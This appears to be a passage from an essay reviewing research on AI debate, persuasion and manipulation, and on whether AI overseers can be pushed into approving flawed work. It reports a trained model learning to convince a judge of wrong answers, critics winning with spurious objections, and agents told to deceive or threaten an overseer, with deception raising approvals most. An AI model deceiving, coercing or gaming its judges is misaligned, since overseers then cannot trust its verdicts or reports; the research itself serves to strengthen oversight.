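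Nobody had threatened the judges. A majority can also be evidence, since several competent judges working independently are less likely to all make the same mistake. But these judges were copies of one model with different instructions, so their agreement was very weak evidence. Judges in a correct minority also tended to give way more often than judges in an incorrect one. On panels of seven that mixed different models, the pattern reversed and discussion made the judges more accurate, which suggests that designers who want a second opinion should ask a different model.

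*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree with a solution or object to it, and neither side had to defend a position it thought false. The researchers scored the judge's verdicts on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, scores were 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when the proposer argued for its solution alone, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

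Elasky and colleagues explain the difference by two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken and treated the objection as testimony to summarize. They acknowledge that with only five pairings, this is a hypothesis. But it fits the idea of rational persuasion well, because an argument that a hearer *can* examine and reject does her little good if she never examines it. Much of debate's benefit in these tasks may come from a single independent objection, since extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

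### Training for the verdict

The debaters in the experiments so far had fixed abilities. In AI debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, the judge's verdict is also a reward, so the systems learn to do whatever wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team used this method to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to check the effects of training.

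When the model argued alone, the judge approved its solutions more and more often while they became less accurate. The model had learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. The team then added a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when it trained alone and 77.3 percent when it trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain from adding the critic is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This matters in practice because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

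In early trials the critic soon won nearly every game, so it must have been winning against correct solutions too. The team had to limit how much it could write, and they think that without some such restriction, the normal result is probably a debater that learns to exploit the judge. They also discuss similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

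More persuasive debaters can therefore make judges more accurate, as they did in Khan's experiments, but the effect depends on how evenly matched the two sides are and on what the judge can check. A system that becomes more persuasive with no opponent may make the judge less accurate. Mathematics also suits debate unusually well, because a clear objection often settles whether a step is right. None of these training experiments was designed to test whether a debater would learn to threaten or bribe its judge.

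### What makes AI persuasive

In experiments on persuasion, one AI system usually talks to one person, with no judge or second debater, and the researchers measure how much the person's attitude changes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how much they agreed with a policy before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

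The models followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. None called for threats or bribes. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a model asked only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

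Much of this fits Stevenson's expectation that reasons would have more effect than emotional language. But he counted false statements as reasons too, and the experiments suggest that listeners often respond to them as they do to true ones. Overall, about 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate under the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive.

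When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than a source of persuasion. A careful developer might therefore be able to keep the information without the errors, but in the meantime a listener can't assume that a conversation full of factual claims contains much good evidence.

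*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The people included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's attitudes by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI still outperformed the debaters after they had spent eight hours studying and practising against it.

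The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly human message length and speed. In ordinary conditions, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The limits also reduced its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

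The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought it had lied. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. False claims aren't evidence, but nearly everything in these conversations looks like evidence and would appear to pass the content test. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes has no time to find out which ones are false.

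In a debate, an opponent could challenge some of a persuader's claims. Debate therefore looks better than a conversation with a single persuader, especially with the strict word limits that Irving and colleagues suggested for other reasons. But explaining what is wrong with a claim usually takes longer than making it, so equal limits might still favour the less scrupulous side.

One of the experiments measured what people did as well as what they thought. After a conversation with an AI system or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI was told to describe what donations achieve, which is clearly relevant to whether to give. It had no way to punish people for refusing or reward them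 for giving.

Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. This fading is only partly reassuring for the overseer of an AI system, because her verdict can take effect long before she changes her mind back.

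### Whether it helps to expose the tactics

Akbulut and colleagues tested for manipulation by giving Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health with people in the UK, the US and India. They told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive anyone in another. A control group read information cards, also selected to favour one side. The researchers recorded what people believed afterwards and whether they would act on it, including with money.

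Across 10,101 participants, the model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how successful it was. A company that measured only whether people changed their minds would therefore miss many failed attempts at manipulation, and might blame a system that had simply argued well. Because the definitions treat coercion as a separate category, we can learn little about threats from this study.

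Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from her. This definition is close to the view of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, and it excludes emotional blackmail by someone who admits what he is doing. On this definition, the obvious remedy is to reveal the influence. Smith and colleagues built a chat interface that labels emotionally manipulative messages as they arrive, explains the tactic and names the incentive behind it.

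An experiment tested the labels on 488 people who asked for advice from an AI system with a harmful hidden objective. People who saw the labels moved 78 percent less towards that objective than people who did not. Labels can evidently help with a problem that one participant described in earlier interviews about a prototype, "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

It is less clear whether the labels made people resist only the manipulation. People who saw them also thought the system less ethical and less reliable, so some may have stopped listening to anything it said. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative system, so the researchers couldn't test whether people would still use good advice. To do that, they would need to add an honest system and see whether mistakenly labelling it put people off its advice too.

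The study measured belief, and none of the tactics involved a real penalty that the system could impose. Labelling can help someone who doesn't know why she feels as she does, but it would not protect an engineer's job if her employer openly threatened her.

### Threats against a model overseer

Smith, Guo and colleagues let an AI system make threats. As far as they know, nobody had specifically studied coercion between AI agents before. In their three oversight tests, one agent asked another, the overseer, to approve a piece of code, a research report or a proposal for handling personal data. Each request had a flaw that gave the overseer grounds to refuse. The researchers told the first agent to get approval by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs in which it had no such instruction.

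In the coercion runs, the agent had tools that could cause trouble for the overseer or for a named person in the scenario, so that its threats were credible. The outcome measured was the overseer's verdict. The experiments did not include bribes.

Averaged over the three tests, an instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by 31.2 percentage points, an instruction to persuade by 18.9 and an instruction to coerce by 5.7. The coercion figure includes many runs in which the agent made no threat, because it was harder to get the models to attempt coercion. In runs where the agent did attempt it, approvals rose by about 15 points, but one of the researchers' corrections reduces that to about 6. In the test on personal data, the researchers found no effect of coercion.

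All three increases also include the effect of persistence. An agent instructed to influence the overseer could keep trying after a refusal, while a comparison run ended with the overseer's first decision. Some overseers who approved on the fourth request might have done so even if the agent had only repeated the request.

The AI overseers in this experiment may be fairly resistant to threats, in which case their developers should worry about lies instead. But the overseer had no salary or family, and what an AI system "fears" may amount to little more than failing at its task. In the simple model of a threatened judge, the effect of a threat depends on how bad the penalty is for her, and we can't tell from the experiment how these penalties compare with the job loss an engineer might fear.

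An overseer might have a decent reason to give in to the threats against a named person, just as the club member might keep quiet for his brother's sake, but that would not be a reason to think the code is safe.

The overseers never gave a threat as their reason for approving. The threats may have had little influence, and the agents' other remarks or persistence may have persuaded the overseers instead. An overseer may also have given in to a threat and then given a more respectable reason in its decision. Someone who read only the decision could not tell which had happened. Anyone who wants to detect coercion of an AI overseer would therefore be wise to keep the whole conversation, not only the explanation that comes with the verdict.

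In a fourth test, two agents negotiated a meeting time. Deception reliably got the first agent a better time. The gains from persuasion and coercion largely disappeared because more negotiations ended without agreement. Unlike a judge, who has to give a verdict, a peer in a negotiation can usually walk away from an unpleasant opponent.

There is much less evidence about how human judges respond to threats from AI, partly because researchers can't ethically do serious harm to participants. They should be able to test mild threats on people who have agreed to this beforehand. For example, an AI debater could threaten to deduct part of the judge's bonus if she decides against it, and the judge would state how likely she thinks each answer is before giving her verdict.

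If the deduction is worth 0.4 of the reward for a correct verdict, the simple model predicts that judges' stated probabilities will not change, but that judges who give the threatening debater's answer a 30 to 50 percent chance of being correct will choose it anyway. If the probabilities also change, the judges are talking themselves into believing the answer that benefits them, as the engineer might after hearing the director's offer.
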